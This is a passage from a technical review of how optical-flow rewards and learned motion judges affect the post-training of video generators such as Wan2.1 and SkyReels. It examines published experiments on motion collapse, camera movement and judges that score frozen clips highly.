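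To separate wanted from unwanted movement, Gemini 3.0-Flash, a vision-language model, rated the motion in each video from 0 to 10, with instructions to penalise distortions heavily. The video prompts fell into four groups, for static or dynamic scenes with a simple or a complex description.

| Prompts | Wan2.1 before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Static scene, simple | 6.32 | 6.50 |
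| Static scene, complex | 5.60 | 5.80 |
| Dynamic scene, simple | 6.01 | 6.55 |
| Dynamic scene, complex | 6.13 | 6.45 |

The rating rose by 0.2 to 0.5 points in all four groups, while optical flow fell by almost two thirds. VideoRepa, another model trained for physical consistency, scored below the untrained Wan2.1 in every group. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that their model has the best dynamics once distortions are discounted.

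The other possibility is that training removed real movement along with the artefacts, and the rating is poorly suited to ruling that out. Its rubric gives around 5 to a static or mostly static video without artefacts, below 5 to a dynamic video with artefacts, and 7 to clear motion with good consistency. It lists the amount of meaningful motion last among its criteria, after shape, distortion at edges and physical plausibility. A model that removes artefacts but also slows its videos down could therefore gain points. The scores after training lie between 5.8 and 6.6, above the score for a clean, mostly static clip and below the score for clear, consistent motion.

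The reward itself is a second reason for doubt because, like other consistency rewards, it favors stillness. A frozen clip has no observed flow, no predicted flow and no change of appearance, so with accurate estimates it earns the maximum on both halves of the reward. A moving clip can match that only if the generator and all the estimating networks make no mistakes.

The experiments with parts of the reward switched off also suggest that some real motion went. With the geometric half alone, the average flow fell only to 5.8 pixels. That half penalises a wobbling background directly, so if wobble had made up most of the original flow, one would expect a larger fall. With the appearance half alone, the flow fell to 1.9. Ackermann and colleagues say themselves that this half judges static and moving regions indiscriminately and substantially reduces how dynamic the videos are. (Their two tables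 give the starting flow as 6.94 and 6.49, probably because of two transposed digits. It makes no difference here.)

The comparison isn't a clean test. The geometric half of the reward alone lowered one measure of inconsistency from 8.2 to 6.8, while the full reward lowered it to 4.6, so some wobble probably remained with the geometric half alone. The appearance half would also suppress objects that change shape, which are artefacts too. But other results also suggest that the reward reduces natural motion. When the researchers swapped in a different depth model, consistency improved further but flow fell to 1.8, and they describe a direct trade-off between rigidity and natural motion at that level. They also report that the reward may stop a tent from waving in the wind.

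The 4.3-pixel drop therefore reflects both removed artefacts and removed motion, in proportions that nobody has measured. The study is good evidence that raw flow is an unreliable measure of motion, but much weaker evidence that the trained model's videos contain as much motion as the original's.

### When camera motion is legitimate

Dou and colleagues criticise Dynamic Degree for conflating camera movement with the movement of things in the scene. In their figures for real footage, recordings of robot arms scored 98% and driving footage scored 88%. Much of the movement in the robot recordings comes from the arms, while in the driving footage the camera moves with the car, but the percentages don't distinguish the two cases.

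Estimated Camera Dynamics complements Dynamic Degree by measuring only the camera's movement. A neural network estimates the camera's position and orientation in each frame. The distance the camera travels and the angle it turns per frame are each averaged over the clip, then rescaled so that the least active clip in the collection gets 0 and the most active gets 1. The score is the larger of the two rescaled averages. A tripod shot of a dancer should score near 0, however wildly the dancer moves.

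Because the measure is rescaled across the collection, a clip's value depends on which other clips are included, so numbers from two studies aren't comparable. It also estimates the movement of a camera that never existed, and a warped background can mislead it. Dou and colleagues used it mainly to check that their instability score did not merely track camera movement. In real footage, the score and camera movement correlated weakly or moderately, from 0.17 to 0.52. In Latte's videos the correlation was 0.79, so the clips with the most camera movement also tended to have the least stable backgrounds, and a flow score would count both as motion.

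Other researchers have also run into optical flow that mixes camera motion with object motion. *DynaTokens* (2026), a study of generators that follow a prescribed camera path, drops the WorldScore benchmark's Motion Magnitude and Motion Smoothness scores because flow from camera movement dominates both. *CameraCtrl* (2024) keeps VBench's Dynamic Degree but applies it only to flow on the main object, identified by a segmentation network. *CameraCtrl II* (2025) also uses segmentation masks to separate object motion from camera motion.

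Removing all of the camera's share of the flow would be wrong for many videos, however. A prompt may ask for a slow pan across a valley where nothing else moves, so the pan is the only movement the clip should contain. *VBench-2.0* (2025), the successor to VBench, tests nine kinds of camera instruction: pan left, pan right, tilt up, tilt down, zoom in, zoom out, orbit, oblique aerial view, and static camera. For most of them, the program tracks points near the edges of the picture and compares their positions at the start and end. Clip B, which ends exactly where it began, would pass as a static camera. *DynamicEval* (2025) collects prompts that call for dynamic camera motion, with 45,000 human annotations on pairs of videos from ten generators. The annotations cover whether the background and foreground objects stay consistent while the camera moves.

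Camera movement is legitimate when the prompt specifies it or it suits the scene, as long as the scene stays consistent as the view changes. But common flow rewards give a smooth pan the same score whether the user asked for a pan or a static camera.

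## What happened when generators were trained on optical-flow rewards?

Two studies describe training on an optical-flow reward in enough detail to judge it. Furuta and colleagues used the uncapped sum in 2024, and their generator's flow score rose by a few per cent at most. Choi and colleagues used the capped average in 2026, and their generator produced far more movement than one trained on the same other rewards without it. Only Furuta and colleagues asked people to rate the videos.

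### An uncapped sum and clips of household objects

Furuta and colleagues used prompts describing everyday actions, such as pushing a calculator across a table or dropping a ball in front of a book. Open models did badly on these prompts, so the group trained its own model, with about three billion weights, on Something-Something-V2, a dataset of 160,000 short clips of people handling objects. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model, classified 53% of the new model's clips as coherent videos that completed the action, compared with 11% of clips from Wan2.1-1.3B, which Choi and colleagues later trained further.

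The experiment used 160 prompts, 120 for training and 40 for testing. The generator made 128 clips for each training prompt, 15,360 in all, and the flow reward scored them. One run trained on the scored clips with reward-weighted regression and another with DPO. A control run trained on the generator's own clips without any reward. Human raters accepted or rejected new clips under the same instructions given to Gemini, which required a clip to complete the action, look coherent and obey physics. The percentages are consistent with eight clips per prompt, or 320 for the test prompts.

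| Training | Flow score, test prompts | Human acceptance, training prompts | Human acceptance, test prompts | Human acceptance, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 409.6 | 19.79% | 18.13% | 19.38% |
| Own clips, no reward | 416.4 | 23.65% | 13.44% | 21.09% |
| Flow reward, regression | 422.0 | 28.75% | 10.00% | 24.06% |
| Flow reward, DPO | 410.7 | 26.88% | 24.06% | 26.17% |
| Gemini's verdicts, regression | – | 33.65% | 23.44% | 31.09% |
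| Gemini's verdicts, DPO | – | 36.04% | 28.13% | 34.06% |

Under regression on the flow reward, the flow score on test prompts rose while the number of clips humans accepted fell from 58 of 320 to 32. A control run without any reward suggests that this was overfitting rather than reward hacking. Its flow score also rose and its acceptance also fell, to 43 clips, and both changes were more than half as large as those under the flow reward. The remaining difference in acceptance could be chance. On the training prompts, acceptance under the flow reward went up, so the model got better at the prompts it had trained on and worse at new ones. Furuta and colleagues suspect that regression and the control run overfit because neither pushes the model away from bad clips, whereas DPO does.

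The flow reward may have made the overfitting worse. On the test prompts, the run with this reward scored lowest of all the runs on image quality, subject consistency and background consistency. GPT-4o, a second vision-language model, accepted 37% of that run's test clips, compared with 48% of the untrained model's. These differences are all in the same direction, but most are small.

DPO with the flow reward improved results for viewers, though probably not because of the flow. Acceptance over all prompts rose from 19.38% to 26.17%, but the flow score on test prompts hardly changed. DPO runs trained on three image-based scores that don't measure movement raised acceptance about as much, to between 24.5% and 26.0%. Training on Gemini's verdicts worked better than any of these, with acceptance reaching 34.06%.

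Furuta and colleagues also compared the scores with human approval across the 160 prompts. Optical flow had a correlation of −0.107 with approval (p = 0.18), so the data don't show a relationship in either direction. The 95% interval runs from about −0.26 to 0.05, which rules out a strong positive correlation. Gemini's verdicts also correlated weakly with approval, at 0.231. But these correlations are across prompts, which call for different amounts of movement. Squeezing toothpaste involves less movement than throwing a flask, whichever clip viewers prefer. A training reward has to pick the better of several clips for the same prompt, and the correlation doesn't measure how well optical flow does that.

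The study also added its flow reward to a generator that already produced a lot of motion and so had little need for the reward. The clips had 16 frames at 192 × 320 pixels. If the researchers calculated flow at that size, a score of 410 over 15 frame pairs means a top-5% flow of about 27 pixels per pair, six times the Dynamic Degree threshold for that size.

The design also left little room for exploits to grow, because all the clips with a flow score came from the original model and training never rewarded new clips from the updated one. The researchers did document over-optimisation with HPSv2, an image-preference score. As DPO training went on, the HPSv2 score rose, the share of clips that Gemini accepted fell, and the videos turned dark without gaining any movement. The paper gives no similar curve for optical flow.

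### A capped average and a generator that had stopped moving

Choi and colleagues trained Wan2.1-1.3B on its own latest clips. In each of 90 rounds, the current version made eight clips for each of 32 prompts, or about 23,000 clips over the whole run. A trick that earned a high reward in one round could therefore become more common in the next.

The experiment compared three mixtures of rewards. The first used VideoAlign's scores for prompt alignment, motion quality and visual quality. The second replaced the visual quality score with HPSv3, and the third added the optical-flow reward to the second. The table also includes the untrained model with and without classifier-free guidance, while the trained models ran without it.

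| Wan2.1-1.3B | Dynamic Degree | Dynamic clips out of 72 | VBench overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no guidance | 54.17 | 39 | 76.02 |
| Untrained, with guidance | 65.28 | 47 | 83.10 |
| VideoAlign only | 2.78 | 2 | 71.04 |
| VideoAlign with HPSv3 in place of visual quality | 5.56 | 4 | 80.39 |
| The same with the flow reward | 75.00 | 54 | 84.13 |

Without the flow reward, the model's videos almost stopped moving, although both reward mixtures included VideoAlign's motion-quality score. This loss of motion was easy to miss in the overall score. With HPSv3, only four of the model's 72 clips were dynamic, yet its overall score was more than four points higher than that of the untrained model without guidance.

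The run with the flow reward produced 54 dynamic clips, compared with four in the run without it. That difference is far too large to be chance, and the runs differed only in the added reward. This is the clearest published evidence that a flow reward can prevent motion collapse.

The gain over the untrained model is less certain because it depends on the baseline. The trained model had 15 more clips counted as dynamic than the unguided model it started from, but only seven more than the guided model, the version Wan2.1 users would normally run. With one clip for each of 72 prompts, sampling noise alone could produce a difference of seven.

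### The same reward with different algorithms

Choi and colleagues trained SkyReels with their modified flow reward, which discounts movement of the whole frame. They also trained it with two closely related algorithms, DiffusionNFT and RAM, on the same mixture of rewards. The first results are for clips of 400 × 640 pixels.

| SkyReels at 400 × 640 | Dynamic Degree | VideoAlign motion quality | HPSv3 |
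|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no guidance | 64.63 | 0.06 | 3.18 |
| Untrained, with guidance | 47.97 | 0.21 | 4.56 |
| DiffusionNFT | 47.56 | 0.61 | 6.43 |
| RAM | 51.22 | 0.49 | 6.57 |
| Choi and colleagues' method | 72.36 | 0.41 | 6.03 |

Only one of the three algorithms increased motion. The other two ended well below the unguided model, even though their training score included a flow reward. The Dynamic Degree figures are consistent with percentages of 246 clips, so the gap between 72.36 and 51.22 is 52 clips, which is probably too large to be sampling noise. Training noise is harder to rule out because each result appears to come from a single run.

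DiffusionNFT and RAM gained slightly more on HPSv3 and motion quality than Choi and colleagues' own method, which kept the model moving. A model can raise a weighted sum of rewards by improving some at the expense of others, and the choice of algorithm evidently affects which ones improve. Choi and colleagues show that all three algorithms use the same kind of loss but differ in how they scale the rewards and how strongly they hold the model to an anchor. RAM pulls the model towards the frozen original, DiffusionNFT towards a slowly changing average of itself, and their own method has no anchor by default. They did not test which of these differences affected motion.

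SkyReels was also trained at its native size of 544 × 960, with half the weight on motion quality and each reward rescaled before mixing. Training lowered Dynamic Degree from 54.10 in the unguided starting model to 49.19, which was still above the guided model's 38.62. The paper describes the result as an improvement, which is fair when compared with the guided model, since people normally run SkyReels with guidance.

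The modified reward may explain part of the weaker result. It is highest when the fastest pixels move 5 pixels per frame more than the picture as a whole. VBench compares every second frame at this frame rate, so with a still camera it measures the same movement as 10 pixels. This is just above Dynamic Degree's threshold of 9.375 pixels at 400 × 640 but below its threshold of 12.75 pixels at 544 × 960. Choi and colleagues mention no change to the reward's limits for the larger size. If they kept the same limits, a clip could get the full flow reward at native resolution and still count as static.

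Neither SkyReels experiment includes a run without the flow reward. It is therefore unknown how much motion the model would have lost without it.

### When the reward is also the test

In the Wan2.1 results, the training reward and the Dynamic Degree test use the same flow statistic and threshold formula, so shake or deformation that earned reward would also raise the test score.

Most of the other scores that rose aren't independent checks either, because they were training rewards. These include the prompt-alignment score, HPSv3, and VideoAlign's motion-quality score, which went from 0.35 to 1.86 for Wan2.1.

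VBench's overall score includes Dynamic Degree, so it is only partly independent of it. VBench gives Dynamic Degree half the weight of each other quality measure, so one point of Dynamic Degree adds about 0.06 to the overall score. The rise from 5.56 to 75.00 is therefore worth about 4.3 points, but the overall score rose by only 3.7, from 80.39 to 84.13. Dynamic Degree thus accounts for the entire gain, and the other parts of the score, taken together, must have fallen by about half a point when the flow reward was added to the mixture.

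Two VBench scores that weren't used in training are relevant to the quality of movement. One is motion smoothness. VBench removes every second frame, has another network fill the gaps from the remaining frames, and measures how far the filled-in frames are from the removed ones. A picture that jumps back and forth would score badly, because the network can't predict the jumps. Wan2.1 scored 98.48 before training with the flow reward and 98.44 after. This is good evidence that the model didn't learn to shake the whole picture violently. It is weaker evidence against a trembling patch, since the score averages over the full frame. A smooth camera drift or a person gliding too fast would still score well.

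The other is temporal flickering, which fell from 98.95 to 97.25. VBench measures this on clips generated from prompts for still scenes. It calculates the average difference in pixel values between neighbouring frames and subtracts it from the full range, so a frozen clip scores 100. The 1.7-point drop means that the average difference more than doubled, from about 1% of the range to almost 3%. Choi and colleagues' method scored lowest of all the methods in their comparison, including two with published scores.

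The drop has several possible causes. The model may have learned to add movement to scenes that should be still, since the reward favors flow whatever the prompt says. It may have produced more flickering texture. The pictures also became sharper, with VBench's image-quality score rising from 54.75 to 72.02, and a slight movement changes the pixels more in a sharper picture. The published scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, because they include no flickering score for the runs without the flow reward.

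A variant run, which anchored the model to the guided version of the original during training, lost less steadiness and gained less motion, scoring 98.26 on flickering and 70.83 on Dynamic Degree. The anchor may not be the reason, because the run also used different training data and scaled the rewards differently. On SkyReels, which was trained with the modified flow reward, the flickering score barely changed, from 96.22 before training to 96.24 after. This would fit the idea that discounting whole-frame movement helps, though the two models differ in many other ways.

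Human ratings of the trained models' videos could have settled much of this, but Choi and colleagues report none. Their paper shows samples as rows of five still frames, 13 frames apart. A reader can spot a melting arm in these stills, but not jitter, flicker or unnatural speed.

Furuta and colleagues did use human raters, but they judged whole clips rather than movement alone. Raters might have rejected a clip because its motion was shaky or because it showed the wrong object, and the acceptance rates don't distinguish between the two. So neither study directly measured whether a flow reward made movement look better or worse to people.

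### Have exploits grown during training?

A short search of preprints found no published run in which camera shake, jitter or excessive speed grew under a flow reward. The search did not cover developers' blogs, code repositories or news reports, where someone might well describe such a failure. The closest cases are experiments that removed parts of a reward to see the effect.

The closest evidence comes from *SHIFT*, a method that trains models to animate still pictures using optical flow and point tracks. With a reward built from optical-flow features alone, the model got the highest motion score in the comparison, but its appearance got worse. Its Fréchet Video Distance, which measures how far a set of generated videos is from real ones, also got worse. *SHIFT* calls this reward hacking, but these measures don't identify what went wrong in the videos. The extra motion might have been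 shake, deformation or fast movement that the model couldn't draw well.

*Stream4D* (2026) also found that more motion came with worse videos, in generators that produce video piece by piece. Its main reward is high when a clip can be reconstructed as a single three-dimensional scene that changes over time. Clips with less motion are slightly easier to reconstruct, so the researchers added a motion reward based on the speed of points in that scene. When they removed the reconstruction reward, the model produced the most motion of any variant, but the videos lost their coherence. In another variant, a term for the amount of motion kept the videos moving but lowered the score for the quality of that motion. The motion reward measured speed in three dimensions rather than optical flow, so this is only indirect evidence about flow rewards.

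Other runs did not end with too much motion. With Fu and colleagues' RAFT reward, movement still declined, but more slowly. Li and colleagues' learned reward, which was trained to reject jitter, kept motion in a video editor near its starting level.

The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that flow rewards are safe, partly because the published runs offered little reward for exploits. Furuta and colleagues' flow score hardly changed. In Choi and colleagues' runs on Wan2.1, the cap and the weight of the other scores limited the reward for extra flow. VideoAlign and HPSv3 would probably have penalized violent shaking or badly deformed bodies more than a slow camera drift, which also earns flow reward.

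The other reason is that nobody checked whether an exploit was growing. Doing so takes either a measure that separates camera movement from object movement or people watching clips from several points in training. Choi and colleagues plotted prompt alignment, motion quality, HPSv3 and Dynamic Degree during training, and all four improved throughout. But three of these were training rewards and the fourth was nearly the same as one of them, so the curves would have looked much the same if part of the new motion had been camera drift.

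## Are learned judges of motion harder to fool?

A learned judge estimates how people would rate a clip's movement, so in principle it can give a low score to a shaken photograph or a melting arm that a flow statistic would reward. But VideoAlign's motion head has scored frozen clips higher than moving ones. Judges retrained or redesigned for movement have been harder to fool with still clips, though there is much less evidence on how they handle shake, flicker and excessive speed.

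### From paired judgements to a motion score

To build a judge of this kind, developers show raters two clips made for the same prompt and ask which one moves better. The judge is usually a vision-language model, a network that takes in pictures and text, with a small output layer added. It gives each clip a score $s$, and the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

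$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

The formula gives a 50% probability that raters choose A when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by 1 and 88% when A leads by 2. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the raters' actual choice. If A leads by 2, the loss is 0.13 when the raters chose A and 2.13 when they chose B. In the second case, training moves the scores towards the opposite order.

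A judge can have a separate output, called a head, for each quality that raters compare. VideoAlign, which some papers call VideoReward, has three heads, for visual quality, motion quality and match with the prompt. With separate heads, developers can give motion its own weight or use the motion head alone.

The judge learns only from the pairs that raters saw. If nobody compared a clip with a copy missing half its frames, the loss does not require the judge to rank those two correctly. Raters comparing ordinary generated clips may also mark down distorted limbs more often than missing movement, and the calmer of two clips tends to have fewer distortions. A judge could then learn to rate less movement as better movement, even though no rater believed that.

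### Held and frozen frames

Li and colleagues tested VideoAlign on 120 clips from VE-Bench, a human-rated collection of video edits. They used the frame-repeating method that had exposed the bias of consistency scores. The hold-2 version of a clip keeps every second frame and shows it twice, hold-4 keeps every fourth frame and shows it four times, and the frozen version repeats the first frame throughout. All versions have the same length.

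| VideoAlign head | Original | Hold-2 | Hold-4 | Frozen | Suppressed version ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion quality | −0.65 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.13 | 98% |
| Match with prompt | −0.17 | −0.49 | −0.51 | −0.76 | 22% |

The motion head gave its highest average score to clips with no motion, while the prompt head gave them its lowest, so the prompt head was better at detecting missing movement. VideoAlign's overall score ranked a motion-suppressed version first in 76% of cases, which is about chance level.

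Frame sampling may explain part of this, because many vision-language judges receive only some of a clip's frames. A judge that received every fourth frame, starting with the first, would get identical pictures from the original, hold-2 and hold-4. It would then score all three the same, but the motion head scored hold-2 above the original in 89% of cases.

Three further attacks suggest that the head somewhat penalises sudden stops and rewards smooth slow motion. When Li and colleagues froze the middle 40% of a clip, the head scored the original higher in 57% of cases. With four short freezes at random points, it did so in 69%. When they slowed the clip down by a factor of five, blending neighbouring frames to keep it smooth, the head scored the original higher in 11% of cases.

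The clips, which come from eight editing methods published in 2023 and 2024, may have contributed. Repeating frames hides any flicker between them, so a head that penalises flicker would favour the repeated frames for a defensible reason. VideoAlign was also designed for generated videos rather than edits.

### The comparison with human raters

To test whether people agreed with the judges, Li and colleagues ran 100 trials with human raters. Each trial showed the editing instruction above two clips, and the raters chose the clip that carried it out better. Sixty trials compared the original with a hold-2 or hold-4 copy. Thirty compared it with a swapped-flow fake, made by moving the pixels of the clip's first frame along the optical flow of an unrelated video. The fake moves smoothly, but its movement is unrelated to the scene, as if a seated dog slid along the path of a passing car. The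 last ten trials were a control that compared two genuine outputs of the same editor.

Raters chose the original over the held copy or the fake in 98% of votes, excluding votes for "about the same". The table shows how often each judge gave the higher score to the clip most raters chose. The composite is the mixture of appearance and consistency scores that favoured stillness in earlier tests, and VideoScore is another learned reward model.

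| Judge | Hold-2 | Hold-4 | Swapped flow | Two genuine clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 23% | 13% | 60% | 30% |
| VideoScore | 33% | 44% | 59% | 50% |
| VideoAlign, overall | 53% | 47% | 63% | 40% |
| VideoAlign, motion head | 20% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Li and colleagues' motion-aware judge | 90% | 93% | 77% | 40% |

Guessing would give about 50%. The motion head's 20% on hold-2 corresponds to about six trials out of 30, and a coin would do that badly less than once in a thousand tries. The head was therefore ranking the clips in the wrong order, which is worse than failing to tell them apart. (The paper gives 23% for the three attacks combined, although the separate figures average 20%.)

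In the swapped-flow test, the motion head scored the fake above the original in about 21 of 30 trials, which casts some doubt on whether learned judges understand what a movement means. A generator trained on this head could gain reward with movement that makes no sense. The fake may score higher because all its pixels come from a single frame, so its appearance hardly changes.

The control trials, which paired two genuine clips, were nearly uninformative. Raters had no clear preference between the clips, and with ten trials, the motion-aware judge's 40% is consistent with a true rate from about 17% to 69%. This matters because post-training also compares genuine clips, all from one generator, and never a clip with a doctored copy.

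The human quality ratings of the 120 VE-Bench edits give better evidence for that situation. The motion-aware judge had a rank correlation of 0.57 with these ratings, the composite 0.55, VideoAlign's overall score 0.46 and its motion head 0.09. The composite agreed with people almost as well as the motion-aware judge, yet it almost always ranked a motion-suppressed clip first. High agreement with human ratings of ordinary clips is therefore weak evidence that a judge will stay reliable once a generator trains against it.

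### Training on judges that tolerate stillness

Li and colleagues also optimised against the composite. In one experiment, they left the editing model unchanged and adjusted the random noise from which it makes a single clip. The first 40 steps matched the clip's appearance to a reference edit, and the next 80 raised the temporal part of the reward. Motion fell by 55%, while the prompt-match score rose from 0.61 to 0.72. In the other, they trained the model's weights, and motion fell by 28% across all clips and by 61% across those that had real movement to begin with.

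Both falls came from the composite, which contains an explicit consistency term, so they don't show what training on VideoAlign's motion head would do. In the nearest test of a learned judge, using VideoScore's temporal-consistency score reduced motion by 21% on one editing model and 42% on another.

For VideoAlign, the evidence comes from text-to-video models. Choi and colleagues' generator almost stopped producing motion under reward mixtures that included the motion head. In *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained the larger Wan2.1-14B on VideoAlign with GRPO, and Dynamic Degree fell from 58.6 to 41.6. The two groups used different algorithms and model sizes, so the loss of motion is less likely to be an accident of one set-up. However, the motion head was only one part of Choi and colleagues' mixtures, so it may not have caused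 the loss there, only failed to prevent it.

Choi and colleagues' SkyReels results also support this, since VideoAlign's motion score and Dynamic Degree ranked their three algorithms in opposite orders. Flow statistics reward movement whether or not it makes sense, while VideoAlign's motion head penalizes bad movement but barely penalizes missing movement.

### Judges that write a verdict

Some developers skip the separate scoring head and ask a general vision-language model for a verdict. They send it the clip, the prompt and a rubric (written criteria with a scale), and a program extracts the score or the winner from the reply. Developers can add criteria in plain words, such as a penalty for unrequested camera movement. When Furuta and colleagues used Gemini's verdicts as a reward, human acceptance rose more than it did with optical flow.

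A model given a written rubric may still fail to detect what the rubric describes. Li and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to rate the quality of clips from 1 to 7. Original edits averaged 5.29, versions with half of the distinct frames removed (hold-2) 5.38, versions with three quarters removed (hold-4) 5.29, and frozen clips 3.71. The model marked down every frozen clip, but removing three quarters of the distinct frames did not lower the average rating.

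UnifiedReward-Flex, a judge by Wang and colleagues, adapts its criteria to the prompt. It compares two clips under three fixed headings, fills in detailed criteria under each heading, and can add more headings. For a scene with a lot of physical contact, it added "Action Dynamics & Physics". It then picks a winner under each heading and an overall winner. The team trained it on 90,000 written evaluations by GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model. They then applied DPO to pairs of its own evaluations, preferring the one that agreed with the human choice or, if both did, the one with better reasoning.

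To turn verdicts into a reward, they generated six clips per prompt and had the judge compare all 15 pairs. A clip's reward is the share of its five comparisons that it wins:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}[x_i \text{ beats } x_j]$$

The final signal weights the average over the fixed headings at 0.7 and the overall winner at 0.3, after rescaling both within the group. The margin of a win doesn't count, so one clip with a greatly inflated score can't dominate the update, but trivial differences count as much as important ones.

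| Generator | Judge used as reward | Dynamic Degree before | Dynamic Degree after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1-14B | VideoAlign | 58.6 | 41.6 |
| Wan2.1-14B | UnifiedReward-Think | 58.6 | 58.3 |
| Wan2.1-14B | UnifiedReward-Flex | 58.6 | 70.8 |
| Wan2.2-A14B | UnifiedReward-Flex | 80.0 | 80.5 |

UnifiedReward-Think is an earlier judge that writes out its reasoning but follows a fixed checklist. Wang and colleagues describe both it and VideoAlign as lowering Dynamic Degree, but the drop was much larger with VideoAlign. The reported scores are all consistent with counts out of 360 clips, truncated to one decimal place. If so, VideoAlign reduced the number of dynamic clips by 61 and UnifiedReward-Think reduced it by one. UnifiedReward-Flex increased it by 44 on Wan2.1 but by only two on Wan2.2, whose clips already had a lot of motion.

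The gain on Wan2.1 is better evidence of added movement than a similar gain under a flow reward would be, because a vision-language judge has little in common with the RAFT-based Dynamic Degree. VBench's scores for motion smoothness and flicker also rose slightly, which makes violent shaking a less likely explanation. Neither result rules out more camera drift.

Wang and colleagues credit the adaptive criteria for the gain in Dynamic Degree. The headings that the judge adds can affect the reward only through the overall winner, and removing the overall winner from the reward lowered VBench's total score only from 83.08 to 82.89. Losing the whole gain in Dynamic Degree would have lowered the total by about 0.7 points. Most of the gain therefore probably came from the detailed criteria under the fixed headings, though the paper doesn't report Dynamic Degree for that run.

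One published example shows that a judge that gives written assessments can separate camera control from natural movement. The prompt asked for a person pouring water from a kettle while the camera remained still. UnifiedReward-Flex gave a clip in which the camera tilted and panned 1 for keeping the camera still and 8 for natural movement. It gave a clip with a fixed camera 9 for keeping the camera still but only 2 for natural movement, because the person stood frozen except for the pouring arm. A single example chosen for a paper doesn't show how reliably the judge makes such distinctions.

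### A retrained motion head

Developers can also retrain the motion head on better labels. For the *LongCat-Video Technical Report*, the Meituan team fine-tuned a VideoAlign-based model on its own labelled clips, in greyscale. The loss on clips held out from training began to rise later with greyscale clips than with colour ones, so the judge still memorised its training data but started later.

The Meituan team trained its generator with GRPO on four equally weighted rewards: two versions of HPSv3, the motion head and a head for prompt match. Standard GRPO divides each clip's difference from the group average by the group's spread, which can magnify noise. Suppose four clips get motion scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. The differences may be noise, but the division turns the top clip's lead of 0.015 over the average into 1.34. To protect the run from judges' errors, the team instead divides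 by the largest spread found for any prompt in the batch. If that is 0.5, the lead becomes 0.03 and hardly affects the update.

The team shows sample frames but no measurements to support its claim that the motion reward offsets HPSv3's pull towards static clips, so the size of the effect is unknown.

This result seems to conflict with Choi and colleagues' finding that their generator lost nearly all its motion under HPSv3 and VideoAlign's motion head. The retrained head may explain the difference, and so may the penalty that kept the Meituan team's generator close to its original version. Choi and colleagues' default runs had no such penalty. Human raters preferred the finished LongCat-Video to Wan2.2 for motion quality, but the two models differ in many ways besides the reward.

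### A video generator as the judge

*Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* (Mi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) builds its judge from the first eight blocks of a Wan2.1 video generator, plus a layer that condenses their output into one score. A video generator processes whole clips at every level of noise, so its internal features might contain information about movement that a judge of finished frames misses.

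Professional annotators had labelled clips, most of them showing people, as qualified, partially qualified or unqualified for motion quality. Mi and colleagues dropped the partially qualified clips and trained the judge to predict whether the rest were qualified or unqualified from versions with random amounts of noise. On held-out clips, the judge was right 84% of the time, compared with 79% for VideoAlign.

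Mi and colleagues train the generator by backpropagating through the judge. The generator denoises a clip up to a random point and takes one more step, and the judge scores the still-noisy result. The gradient passes back through that last step only. This uses much less memory than backpropagating through a judge of finished video, because nothing has to be decoded into frames. To prevent over-optimisation, they alternate each update with an ordinary training step on real videos.

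Their paper reports Dynamic Degree gains of up to 56 points, from 25 to 81, for Wan2.1-14B at 720p on the researchers' own test of 100 prompts. On VBench, the score rose by 23.61 points, from 61.11 to 84.72. The 480p results show why the in-house figures should be treated with caution.

| Wan2.1-14B at 480p | Dynamic Degree, in-house test | Dynamic Degree, VBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22 | 68.06 |
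| Ordinary training on real videos | 44 | 62.50 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 60 | 65.28 |
| Backpropagation through an image reward | 38 | 62.50 |
| Mi and colleagues' method | 68 | 76.39 |

Every method raised the in-house score, even ordinary training without a reward. The test prompts come from the same collection of portrait videos as the training footage, so part of the gain probably comes from training on that footage. Only Mi and colleagues' method also improved on VBench, and at 480p that gain was six clips out of 72. No run used ordinary training alone at 720p, so it is unclear how much of the 56-point gain there came from the judge.

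Another reason for doubt is that the judge's pass mark clearly didn't require much movement. Before training at 720p, the judge rated 94 of the 100 in-house clips as qualified, while Dynamic Degree counted 75 of them as static, so at least 69 static clips must have passed. After training, the number of dynamic clips more than tripled, but the number that passed rose only to 95. However, training uses the judge's continuous score, which may still favour movement among clips that pass.

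The gains don't seem to come from distorted bodies, since VBench-2.0's score for human anatomy rose from 68.88 to 90.40 at 720p. Thirty professional raters also compared videos for 25 prompts and generally preferred Mi and colleagues' results to those of the three other training methods. However, they judged overall quality, and the comparison left out the untrained model.

### Giving the judge movement as an input

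Li and colleagues traced their own judge's weakness to its internal features. They trained a simple classifier to tell original clips from altered ones using only the features of their base judge, a fine-tuned version of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B. It separated originals from frozen clips with 96.2% accuracy, but from hold-2 and hold-4 clips with only 52.9%, hardly better than guessing. Further training on held frames, without changing the network, didn't help with hold-2.

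Their motion-aware judge therefore receives an extra input, the change in each pixel between neighbouring frames:

$$\Delta_t = \tanh(x_{t+1}-x_t)$$

$x_t$ is frame $t$, and tanh keeps every value between −1 and 1 so large changes don't swamp small ones. A repeated frame gives a difference of exactly zero, which makes repeats easy to detect.

The training loss had three terms. Two were Bradley–Terry losses, one comparing the original with a held or frozen copy and the other comparing it with a jittered copy. The third kept the judge's overall scores in line with the base judge's on ordinary edits. Li and colleagues then removed one component at a time.

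| Version of the judge | Original beats hold-2 | Original beats jitter | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 0.57 |
| Without frame differences | 47% | 67% | 0.56 |
| Without jitter pairs | 100% | 53% | 0.49 |
| Without the link to the base judge | 87% | 100% | 0.40 |

The complete judge never ranked a held or frozen clip first on VE-Bench, and it scored originals above three kinds of suppression it had not been trained on in 91% to 100% of cases. Fine-tuning with it as the reward raised motion by 1% on one editing model and 9% on another. The comparison with the composite on the first model covers few videos, probably only six with real movement, since six wins out of six would give the reported significance level of 0.016.

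### Shake, flicker and excessive speed

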